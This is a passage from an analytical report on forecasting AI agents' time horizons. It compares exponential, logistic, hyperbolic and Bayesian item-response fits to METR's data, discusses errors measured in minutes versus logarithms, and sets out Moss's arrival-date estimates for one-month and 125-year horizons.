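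This second break concerns one company and an index, so it does not give a new doubling time for horizons. It does affect which curve to fit, because a piecewise trend with two breaks in the same direction starts to resemble a superexponential one. Their forecasts still differ, because only the superexponential trend keeps accelerating.

### Which systems count

METR's trend describes the frontier, so the fit excludes systems that were well behind the best at release. METR counted 17 of the 33 systems with horizons on version 1.0 as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 on version 1.1. Excluding the others suits a forecast of when any AI system will reach a threshold. If the fit included cheaper and smaller systems, its slope would partly depend on how many of them METR tested each year.

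Counting only record-setters biases the estimated horizons upward, because a system can set a record through a lucky measurement. If two systems have the same true horizon, and each is measured with an independent error whose standard deviation is half a doubling, the higher estimate will be too high by 0.28 doublings on average. With four such systems, the highest will be too high by 0.51. If METR tests more systems with similar horizons in later years, this bias grows over time and makes the trend too steep. The actual bias is probably smaller than in these examples, because the systems share much of their measurement error.

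METR warns against treating its list as complete, and in September 2026 its page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Forecasters also choose whether to fit only released systems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the company's recent speed-up at 1.7, and according to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased systems. thezvi accepts that with public systems alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in pace. A jump would shift a forecast only once, as an error in the starting horizon does, whereas a faster pace would shorten every later doubling.

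### Joining two task suites

Version 1.1 has no horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because running them would have required significant changes to the software that lets AI systems use tools. For its trend since 2019, METR therefore kept the version 1.0 horizons for these three systems and combined them with version 1.1 horizons for the rest. The combined series has the same 196-day doubling time as the old one, though METR notes that its points fit a straight line slightly less well.

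The overall slope stayed the same because the middle of the series fell while the recent end rose. On the new suite, the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. That drop lengthens the doubling time between GPT-2, at two seconds, and GPT-4 from about 6.7 months to 7.3. Growth after 2023 then looks faster by comparison, so part of the kink comes from the new suite.

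The join may distort the early segment, depending on how GPT-2 and its successors would have scored on the new tasks. All 73 new tasks came from a collection whose shortest tasks take about a minute, far longer than GPT-2's horizon, so GPT-2's estimated horizon might have changed very little. No single factor could convert horizons between the two versions, because some horizons fell and others rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. It switched its evaluation software at the same time, but attributes only a small share of the changes to the switch.

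The same problem will return with the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the updated plot still shows some capabilities growing exponentially. If forecasters join the new horizons to the old ones, any shift in level will fall at the recent end of the series, where it would distort a fit to a short window far more than a fit to a long one.

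### The long window and the short one

The main argument for starting the fit in 2019 is that the long-run doubling time is stable. It hardly depends on any one system, and nobody chose 2019 because growth looked unusual from that year on. Kwa and colleagues also found that their trend for 2023 to 2025, without the very short tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. By contrast, the estimated doubling time since 2024 has fallen from 143 days to 109 as newer systems entered the fit, and to 89 with the new suite. That estimate also relies on the horizons that are hardest to measure. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

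There is also reason to expect the recent pace to fade. Newsroom America credits recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that a computer can check automatically. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power does.

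One reason to start the fit later is that the early points measure a different kind of task. Horizons from before 2023 depend on 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, while later horizons depend on multi-step work. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between the two kinds of task, so the slope from GPT-2 to GPT-4 may be a poor guide to how quickly agents are improving now. Epoch AI's index also began rising faster in spring 2024, and the systems that followed o3 have kept well ahead of the long-run pace.

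Forecasters can weigh both windows, as Cotra did in January 2026. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above the somewhat less than 20 hours that the long-run trend implied, because recent growth might be faster. Extending Opus 4.5's horizon at the 109-day doubling time since 2024, as measured on the task suite then in use, would have given about 60 hours. On a logarithmic scale, her forecast was therefore less than a quarter of the way from the long window's forecast to the short one's.

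The weights should depend on the distance to the threshold. With a doubling time of 89 days, a forecast of 167 hours assumes that the recent pace will last another 11 months from February 2026, which is a modest assumption because it has already lasted two years. A forecast of 125 working years assumes that it will last another three and a half years. A piecewise trend can allow for a later slowdown by including a break in the future. If horizons double every 89 days until February 2028 and every 196 days after that, they still reach 167 hours in January 2027, but they reach 125 working years in May 2031 instead of July 2029.

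## Logistic and hyperbolic fits to the published horizons

None of METR's own trends has a ceiling, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth may already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic trend to METR's published horizons and put its inflection, when growth in minutes starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. About six months earlier, a post on the forum LessWrong had fitted a hyperbola to most of the same horizons and predicted that they would become infinite by November 2026 at the latest. Both results depend heavily on measuring the curve's errors in minutes rather than in the logarithm of minutes.

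### A plain logistic and a two-part model

Ge and colleagues used version 1.0 of METR's data. From 28 AI systems they kept the 15 that METR labels state of the art, starting with GPT-2 in February 2019 and ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their first model is a logistic trend in minutes:

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀) / τ))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection, and τ determines how quickly the curve rises. The fitted values minimise the average squared gap, in minutes, between the curve and the horizons. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a logistic fit puts the inflection far in the future, but the new fit puts it five months before the last system.

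The second model offers a reason why growth could look exponential and still be close to its end. It treats reasoning, the ability of newer systems to work through a problem at length before answering, as a separate technology that multiplies what the base system can do:

H(t) = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

B (base ability) and R (reasoning) are logistic curves that run from 0 to 1, and R applies only to systems trained to reason. Because the two parts multiply, fast growth in reasoning can make up for slowing growth in base ability. Ge and colleagues fitted this model to pass/fail results on individual tasks. They estimated the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released the first reasoning system, o1-preview, and the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then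 levels off. Under this model, exponential growth would continue only with another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues leave open how likely that is.

They also prove that a simpler product, of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections, grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection, and that each inflection then lowers the growth rate by about one until growth stops after the last. Because its growth rate never rises, this product can't reproduce the speed-up in 2024. The fitted model can, because reasoning adds a factor that earlier systems did not have.

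The fitted dates are based on little data. The trend in the two-part model has six parameters fitted to 15 systems, at most about half of which can reason. The inflection for reasoning falls more than six months after the last data point. Base ability is also hard to observe separately after late 2024, because nearly every later system in the sample can reason.

Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They acknowledge that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that the multiplicative assumption still needs testing. ICML, a machine-learning conference, accepted a version of the paper as a 2026 position paper under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract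 repeats the claim that the inflection has passed and mentions no newer data, but adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error in minutes:

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | Passes and fails on tasks | 204 |
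| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible (spline) parts | Passes and fails on tasks | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | Passes and fails on tasks | 2,875 |

The logistic has by far the smallest error in the table, but it is also the only curve whose parameters were chosen to make that error small. The two-part model with exponential parts, in the last row, becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's line almost exactly. Its error is eight times larger than METR's because its parameters were chosen to fit something else. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason.

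To see what squared error in minutes rewards, suppose that a curve gives a system (1 + r) times its measured horizon H. Then

squared error in minutes = r² × H²

squared error in doublings = (log₂(1 + r))²

For a given percentage miss, the squared error depends on the horizon only in the first formula. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on version 1.0, so a curve that is 20% too high misses it by 27 minutes, and the squared error is about 750 square minutes. For GPT-2, with its two-second horizon, the same 20% is a miss of 0.4 seconds, and the squared error is 0.00004 square minutes. The miss therefore counts 17 million times as much for GPT-5. In doublings, the squared error is 0.07 for both models.

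A fit in minutes is mostly a fit to the newest few systems. The exponential's mean squared error of 340 over 15 systems adds up to about 5,100, and one system could account for nearly all of that. If the exponential gave GPT-5 a horizon of 66 minutes instead of 137, about one doubling too low, that squared error alone would be about 5,000.

Least squares works best when the errors are about the same size for every point. Errors in time horizons are closer to a constant proportion of the horizon than to a constant number of hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of twelve, or about 60 hours, while GPT-2's two-second horizon is very unlikely to be off by even a few minutes. A logarithmic scale is therefore more natural for fitting horizons. A forecaster who wants recent systems to count for more can choose a later start date, which makes that choice explicit and still treats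 the errors as proportional.

Whether a logistic trend has an inflection depends on the scale. On a logarithmic axis it has none, because its growth rate falls from the start. At t₀ the growth rate is half its early value, so the horizon takes twice as long to double. METR's horizons instead doubled faster from 2024 than before. Gregory Lewis argues in an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. A forecaster can also put the ceiling on underlying ability instead of minutes, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does.

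### The implied ceiling

At the inflection, t equals t₀, so the exponential term in the logistic formula equals 1 and the horizon is K/2, half the ceiling K. Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but their results allow a fairly good estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in late February 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in early August. A straight line between them gives about 105 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 210 minutes (3.5 hours).

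The published error limits how high the logistic curve's ceiling can be. A mean squared error of 27 over 15 systems gives a total of about 410, so the curve can't miss any one system by more than about 20 minutes. That puts the curve at no more than about 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out. It was lower at its midpoint two months earlier, and the ceiling is twice the midpoint value, so the ceiling is below 5.3 hours.

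A logistic with a ceiling of 210 minutes that also passes near Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an early doubling time of about 80 days. It puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at less than half a minute, compared with METR's estimate of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2's at less than a millisecond. These errors are very large as ratios, but when horizons are measured in minutes, GPT-4 adds less than 2 to the mean squared error and GPT-2 adds almost nothing.

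Horizons had passed three and a half hours before the preprint appeared on 9 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, which also came out in November 2025 but is not among the 15 systems, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the preprint.

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon comes from the newer task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the logistic's ceiling by the same 55% gives 5.4 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. The March 2026 correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Ge and colleagues used horizons from before the correction, so corrected data would probably lower their ceiling.

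Counting doublings avoids converting horizons between suites. A logistic curve has exactly one doubling left at its inflection, where it is at half its ceiling. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks before the inflection, when the curve had less than one and a half doublings left. On the newer suite, Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.6 doublings above o3's, which is more than the curve had left when o3 came out.

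METR's long-run exponential was also too low. Doubling GPT-5's horizon on the newer suite every 196 days gives between six and seven hours for February 2026. Horizons can run ahead of an exponential for a while and later return to it, but a system well above the logistic's ceiling shows that the ceiling was too low.

The two-part model has not failed in the same way. It puts reasoning at half its maximum in June 2026, so the reasoning factor can grow by less than a factor of two after that. If base ability has almost stopped growing by then, the curve levels off at less than twice its mid-2026 value. Extending GPT-5's horizon at the long-run pace gives about 11 hours for July 2026 on the newer suite, which suggests a ceiling of around 20 hours. The forecast would then never reach a one-month horizon. The exponential growth in METR's plot, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute, ran to Claude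 Mythos in May 2026. This growth is little evidence against the two-part model, because the model's curve was supposed to match the exponential until July. METR's suite also measures horizons poorly above 16 hours, where the two curves separate.

### A hyperbola with the same flaw

The LessWrong user Valentin2026 had used error in minutes to argue for much faster growth. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, written soon after METR measured GPT-5, he fitted the curve

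H(t) = A / (t₁ − t)^q

which becomes infinite at t₁. He took the idea from condensed-matter physics, where some quantities grow without limit in this way near a critical point. This hyperbola is a curve in the horizon itself, unlike Epoch AI's, which is a curve in its logarithm. It is in fact the shrinking-doublings trend in another notation, with each doubling shorter than the last by a fraction

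α = 1 − 2^(−1/q)

A 10% reduction per doubling corresponds to a q of about 6.6. The table gives Valentin2026's date for an infinite horizon at each q. Subtracting the gap he reports between the one-month threshold and an infinite horizon gives the date for 167 hours. That gap and the infinite-horizon date also determine the curve's value on 1 February 2026.

| q | Each doubling shorter by | Infinite horizon | 167 hours | Horizon on 1 February 2026 |
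|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | already infinite |
| 2 | 29% | 6 May 2026 | April 2026 | 19 hours |
| 3 | 21% | 15 November 2026 | July 2026 | 10 hours |
| 4 | 16% | 29 May 2027 | October 2026 | 8 hours |
| 5 | 13% | 11 December 2027 | December 2026 | 7 hours |

Higher values of q fitted better, but he ruled out anything above 3 because the corresponding exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and because he thought an infinite horizon should follow within a few months of a one-month horizon. His preferred dates therefore depend partly on these two assumptions, not only on the published horizons.

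Valentin2026 also reported that the hyperbola had a much smaller squared error than an exponential. Another user, gjm, checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. It then compared their errors on the original scale, which favored the hyperbola. In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, gjm reports a total error of 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the original exponential. When he fitted the exponential to the horizons as well, its error fell to 0.11. A hyperbola fitted to the logarithms had an error of about 6.9. Valentin2026 acknowledged the mistake and put a correction at the top of his post.

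The refitted exponential also shows that the doubling time depends strongly on whether the fit measures error in minutes or in logarithms. Its growth rate, which gjm gives in a comment under the original post, corresponds to a doubling time of 137 days. Fits to the logarithms of METR's horizons since 2019 gave about seven months. Both fit an exponential from the same start date, but the fit in minutes gives almost no weight to the early systems, so it has much the same effect as a later start date.

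gjm did not conclude that growth would stay exponential. A double exponential looked almost the same over the measured period and had a similar error, but predicted much faster growth. An S-shaped curve had a lower error than the exponential, as he expected from its extra parameters, and predicted much slower growth. He thought the exponential was a decent choice for short extrapolations and advised extreme caution beyond that.

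The measured horizon of Opus 4.6 supports that advice. Ge and colleagues' logistic, which had the smallest error of all the curves in their table, gives about three hours for 1 February 2026. gjm's exponential gives about five and a half hours, and Valentin2026's rejected hyperbola with q = 3 gives 10 hours. The hyperbola is closest to the measured 12 hours, but the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours also contains the exponential and the hyperbolas with q from 2 to 5, so the measurement doesn't show that the hyperbola is right. It does exclude the logistic, even after a 55% adjustment for the new suite.

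Epoch AI compared the curves more fairly by testing them on later systems, using the logarithms of the horizons. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of its four measures, including METR's horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. The reasoning systems had a one-off jump in level and then improved two to three times as fast. This supports Ge and colleagues' decision to treat reasoning separately, but not their ceiling, which Epoch AI did not test. Its curved candidates could only bend upwards, so a slowdown could appear only as a change between two straight lines.

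### Why early data cannot date a plateau

The best-known criticism of the logistic fit is Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for wrongly predicted plateaus. Second are energy forecasts that kept expecting solar installation to level off, and third are United Nations projections that kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise. A chart in the essay shows the first AI system released after the paper far above the fitted curve. Alexander accepts that exponential growth always ends, but he sees no reason for it to end when someone analyses it, and he offers a default rule for estimating how long a trend will last.

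His examples are all forecasts that failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts succeed. He also describes a plateau that did occur, in the airspeed record. The paper claimed only that a plateau was plausible, and one system above the curve does not disprove that. A narrower objection still holds, which is that forecasters can't use a curve fitted before growth slows to predict when it will slow.

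Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. The damping term in a logistic trend, 1 − H/K, barely differs from 1 early on, so early data constrain the growth rate much better than the ceiling, K. Three points would determine the ceiling of an exact logistic with no noise, but with noise, a wide range of ceilings fits about equally well.

The slowdown may not follow a logistic curve either. Sandberg and colleagues describe a case where growth is exactly exponential until half the ceiling and slows only after that. No one could locate the ceiling from measurements below the halfway point, even perfect ones. If time horizons behaved this way, a record that ended at 12 hours would fit a ceiling of 25 hours and one of a million hours equally well. Fitting a logistic would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but its apparent precision would come from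 the choice of curve.

Logistic fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as it grew. Until the real inflection arrived, the fitted one stayed close to the date of the forecast. An inflection at the present date implies a ceiling of twice the current level. They found the same tendency in published forecasts. One peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. An inflection five months before the last AI system is consistent with this pattern. In the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, Theodore Modis likewise warns that logistic fits are often biased towards a low ceiling.

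Modis has also measured how uncertain these ceilings are when the process really is logistic, using simulations he ran with Alain Debecker (Modis 2007, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*). In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis describes some 35,000 fits to artificial data and tabulates the error in each parameter by how noisy the data are and how much of the curve they cover. The ceiling can be quite precise late in the process. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies the tables to American crude oil from traditional extraction, where the data cover 85% of the curve, and obtains a ceiling accurate to within 2.8% at 95% confidence.

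Time horizons do not meet the conditions for using these tables. Debecker and Modis state their rule of thumb for data that cover at least half of the S-curve, with each point known to better than 10%, and horizons are far less precise than that. Checking the first condition also requires knowing the ceiling, which is what the fit is supposed to estimate. GPT-5 was 65% of the way to a ceiling of 210 minutes, which would seem to be enough, but only 0.2% of the way to a ceiling of 1,000 hours. The tables measure parameter uncertainty, and a forecaster has to assume that growth is logistic before using them.

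Predicting when a plateau will occur therefore requires information about its cause. Alexander notes that an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and that epidemic forecasters can estimate how many people are still susceptible. For AI agents, comparable information might include how quickly developers can build data centres and how long they can keep finding new sources of training data.

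## Four trend shapes in one Bayesian model

Curves fitted to METR's published horizons depend on how METR converted task results into horizons. In February 2026, Jonas Moss used the task results themselves to estimate each AI system's ability, each task's difficulty and the trend all at once. His LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tries four trend shapes. All four fit the results about equally well, but three reach a horizon of 125 years on dates up to two and a half years apart, and the fourth almost never reaches it.

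### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Moss started from the two-parameter logistic model, an item response model that has been standard in educational testing since the 1960s. Suppose 200 students sit an exam with 50 questions. Their raw marks are an imperfect measure of ability, because the marks depend on which questions happened to be on the paper. The model instead gives each student an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

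P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A question's discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with ability. Multiplying three by two barely separates strong students from weak ones because nearly everyone can do it, but a simple proof separates them well.

In Moss's version the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Ability and difficulty have no natural unit, so he linked difficulty to t, the time the task takes a person:

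b = c + κ × ln(t) + ε

The constants c and κ are the same for every task. The random part, ε, allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty, whereas METR's success curves treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. A ten-minute task of this kind would be as hard as an average 47-minute task. At two standard deviations, it would be as hard as an average task of nearly four hours.

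A system's 50% time horizon is the length at which the average difficulty equals its ability, so

ln(time horizon) = (θ − c) / κ

Ability that rises in a straight line therefore gives an exponential trend in the horizon, and ability that bends upwards gives a superexponential one.

This conversion works only if difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Moss checked this and saw little curvature. *BRIDGE* (2026), which applies the same kind of item response model to several benchmarks, also found a straight line, and a time horizon that doubles about every six months. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes suggests that the line is only approximate. The bigger problem for forecasts is that METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody has checked the line at the lengths that matter for a one-month or 125-year horizon. If difficulty rises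 more slowly beyond 30 hours, steady growth in ability would produce a superexponential trend in horizons.

The last part of the model relates ability to release date:

θ = f(release date) + δ

The term δ is a random deviation for each AI system, which allows systems released on the same day to differ in ability. For f, Moss tried a straight line (two parameters), a quadratic (three), a power law (three) and a saturating curve (four). The saturating curve has a ceiling on ability instead of minutes.

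### Fitting both stages together

In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's least-squares trend line treats this estimate as exact. Resampling puts an interval around the trend, as Moss acknowledges, but each resampled line still gives every system the same weight.

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Moss's software drew 4,000 sets of values from the posterior. Each set contains an ability for every AI system, a difficulty for every task and a trend that is consistent with both. The trend is steeper and the arrival date earlier in sets where the most recent systems are more capable. Each set gives one arrival date, so the spread of the 4,000 dates includes the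 uncertainty from the first stage. A system whose ability is poorly known has less influence on the trend.

A joint fit also shares information between AI systems. If several weak systems complete a supposedly ten-hour task, the estimated difficulty of that task falls, which affects the estimated ability of every system that attempted it. METR fits a separate success curve to each system, so it can't use that information.

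Moss also gave each task its own discrimination, as is usual in item response models, whereas METR gives each AI system its own slope. Some evidence suggests that METR's separate slopes add more noise than information. When METR tested how well different success curves predicted task families excluded from the fit, a logistic curve with one slope for all systems did best.

### Why the fit scores are nearly equal

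Moss compared the four shapes by ELPD-LOO, which measures how well a Bayesian model predicts each observation when fitted to all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the observed outcomes, so higher is better. The four scores differ by at most about six points. More than a dozen AI systems and 228 tasks make roughly 3,000 combinations, so a six-point difference means the probability assigned to each outcome was about 0.2% higher on average.

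The Brier scores are also nearly identical, at about 0.067. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

These tied scores show that all four shapes can describe past data, but another test might still separate them. ELPD-LOO usually leaves out one task result at a time. If Moss's does too, the model can still estimate the ability of the system that produced the missing result from that system's 200 or so other results, whichever trend it uses. Even a badly wrong trend would then lower the score only slightly. Epoch AI's test was more demanding because it required predictions for AI systems released after the period used for the fit.

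Thomas Kwa of METR objected that Moss had used only results from version 1.1 of the task suite. Kwa expected most of the shapes to fit the longer record since 2019 poorly, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would do best. Moss then combined versions 1.0 and 1.1 and fitted all four shapes again. The scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. The older systems added a visible kink, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. Moss still prefers version 1.1 alone, because the kink comes roughly where those data begin and he sees little reason to go back further.

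Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who extended Moss's model, later added a piecewise trend. The best break date was in early 2024, which agrees with the kink in METR's horizons and in Epoch AI's index. The slope was more than seven times as steep after the break as before it, but Korenblit found that the piecewise trend and the straight line fitted almost equally well. He gave the piecewise trend 64% of the weight and called this a lean, not a clear win. Since such a sharp change of slope hardly affects the score, the score probably can't reveal a gentle bend either.

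### The arrival dates

The table gives Moss's mean arrival dates at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Each interval contains 95% of the dates drawn from the posterior. The table omits the saturating trend because it almost never reaches either threshold.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (straight line in ability) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
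| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

The 125-year threshold represents the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as the full automation of coding. For this threshold, the choice of shape matters more than the uncertainty within the exponential trend. The exponential's interval is 28 months wide, but its mean is 31 months later than the quadratic's. Under the exponential alone, the chance of reaching the threshold before June 2031 is less than 2.5%, although the other two trends fit equally well and have means before then. For the one-month threshold, the means differ by ten months and the intervals overlap heavily.

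The power law can curve upward or downward, and it becomes a straight line when its exponent is one. Moss concluded from the power law's posterior that the data don't support subexponential growth, at least in this model.

The exponential version has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That matches METR's 131 days since 2023, yet Moss's one-month date of September 2028 is much later than the May 2027 of the earlier example. Much of the difference comes from the length of the month, since Moss's date fits a calendar month of 730 hours better than a working month of 167. September 2028 is 33 months after the release of GPT-5.2, the latest AI system in his data, and at 4.3 months per doubling the horizon would grow about 200-fold in that time. To reach 730 hours, it would have to start at about 3.6 hours, a plausible horizon for the leading systems of December 2025.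 A working month would imply a starting horizon of only about 50 minutes, less than a fifth of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

So Moss almost certainly used calendar hours. His 125 years must be calendar years too, because 125 years is 1,500 months, and the 46 months between the exponential's two dates is about how long it would take to grow 1,500-fold. Switching to working hours makes the exponential's dates about nine months earlier, December 2027 and October 2031. The quadratic and the power law would move by roughly five to seven months, because their doubling times are shorter by then.

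That still leaves about seven months between Moss's one-month date and May 2027. The earlier example started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, but Moss's exponential gives less than five hours for February 2026. His figure is lower because his data end before Opus 4.6 and his trend doesn't have to pass through the newest system.

### Two meanings of 80% success

Moss's model can give a horizon for any success rate without a new fit, but he had to choose between two definitions of the 80% horizon. The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the task length at which it would complete 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

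The 50% horizon is the same for a task of typical difficulty as for the average over random tasks, because easier tasks raise the average success rate as much as harder ones lower it. The 80% horizon is shorter for the average over random tasks. When the chance of success on a typical task is 80%, it can be at most 20 percentage points higher on an easier task of the same length, but up to 80 points lower on a harder one. The average is therefore below 80%, and the tasks have to be shorter to bring it back up.

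Moss considers the marginal horizon the one that matters in practice, and says METR's figures overstate it by roughly a factor of ten. METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss estimates a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. For the leading systems in his data, the marginal horizon is about six minutes. He admits that this sounds short, since AI systems often complete longer tasks for him, but he is willing to believe it because they usually need several tries to get the details right.

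The typical and marginal dates for 80% success are as follows:

| Trend | Threshold | Typical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | One month | February 2029 (July 2028 – October 2029) | October 2030 (December 2029 – October 2031) |
| Quadratic | One month | February 2028 (May 2027 – February 2029) | January 2029 (December 2027 – August 2030) |
| Power law | One month | April 2028 (August 2027 – June 2029) | June 2029 (May 2028 – February 2031) |
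| Exponential | 125 years | December 2032 (October 2031 – March 2034) | August 2034 (April 2033 – February 2036) |
| Quadratic | 125 years | February 2030 (August 2028 – July 2032) | December 2030 (February 2029 – December 2033) |
| Power law | 125 years | September 2030 (February 2029 – June 2033) | September 2031 (September 2029 – March 2035) |

The effect on the dates is modest for a gap this large. Moss gives the example of a forecaster who believes in superexponential growth, weights the quadratic and the power law equally, and expects the automated coder to arrive when the 80% success time horizon reaches 125 years. The mean date is about June 2030 with the typical definition and April 2031 with the marginal one, a difference of 0.9 years.

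The delay is short because changing the definition lowers the trend without changing its pace. On the exponential, the delay is 20 months, or 4.7 doublings of 4.3 months each. On the quadratic and the power law, doublings take only two to three months when the horizon is near 125 years, so the same 4.7 doublings take 10 to 12 months. A gap of 4.7 doublings also means that Moss's typical and marginal horizons differ by a factor of about 25, more than the factor of ten between his marginal horizons and METR's.

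### Which definition METR's method approximates

Moss at first described METR's 80% horizons as roughly typical. Kwa replied that they are closer to marginal. METR fits its success curve to all attempts at tasks of about a given length, easy and hard, and never estimates what an average task of that length would be. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, added that when a success curve has no separate term for difficulty, more variation among tasks of the same length makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter.

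Moss conceded that METR's horizons are not the typical kind, but he doubted that they are marginal. A marginal horizon requires averaging over the random part of difficulty, and he didn't see how METR's method could do that without an explicit calculation.

Kwa and Barry seem to be right. Averaging over the actual tasks serves much the same purpose as averaging over a fitted distribution, as long as the logistic curve follows the success rates reasonably well. One of the alternative methods in METR's March 2026 note provides a check, because it smooths the success rates directly without assuming a logistic curve. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 67 minutes with that method and about 70 minutes with the logistic one. Opus 4.6 is newer than the systems in Moss's data, but two months of progress can't explain the difference between an hour and six minutes.

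Moss's estimate of the variation in difficulty also points to a much smaller gap. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, one task in five is at least 0.84 standard deviations harder than average. Each standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying task length by 4.7, so these tasks are as hard as average tasks at least 3.7 times as long. If a system always completed tasks below its ability and always failed those above it, its 50% horizon would therefore be 3.7 times its marginal 80% horizon. Because success is partly a matter of chance, the actual factor is about five.

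The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al.) reported the same ratio. Moss's exponential reaches one month at 80% marginal success 25 months later than at 50%, which implies a ratio of more than 50. Normally distributed difficulty could produce such a gap only if one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about 100 in task length. Some tasks may distinguish so poorly between strong and weak systems that even strong ones often fail them, which would widen the gap, but Moss attributes the gap to variation in difficulty. If the true ratio is nearer five, his marginal dates for the exponential are about 15 months too late.

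The same result puzzled Kwa. He put the 80% horizon of what he took to be Opus 4.5 at about 110 minutes under Moss's typical definition and five minutes under the marginal one, compared with METR's own figure of 42 minutes. Barry had also built a Bayesian version of METR's model using the marginal definition, but his 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice METR's. Barry attributed part of the difference to how he selected the data, and most of his results were within the range of uncertainty. The two Bayesian models therefore gave 80% horizons more than ten times apart under the same definition.

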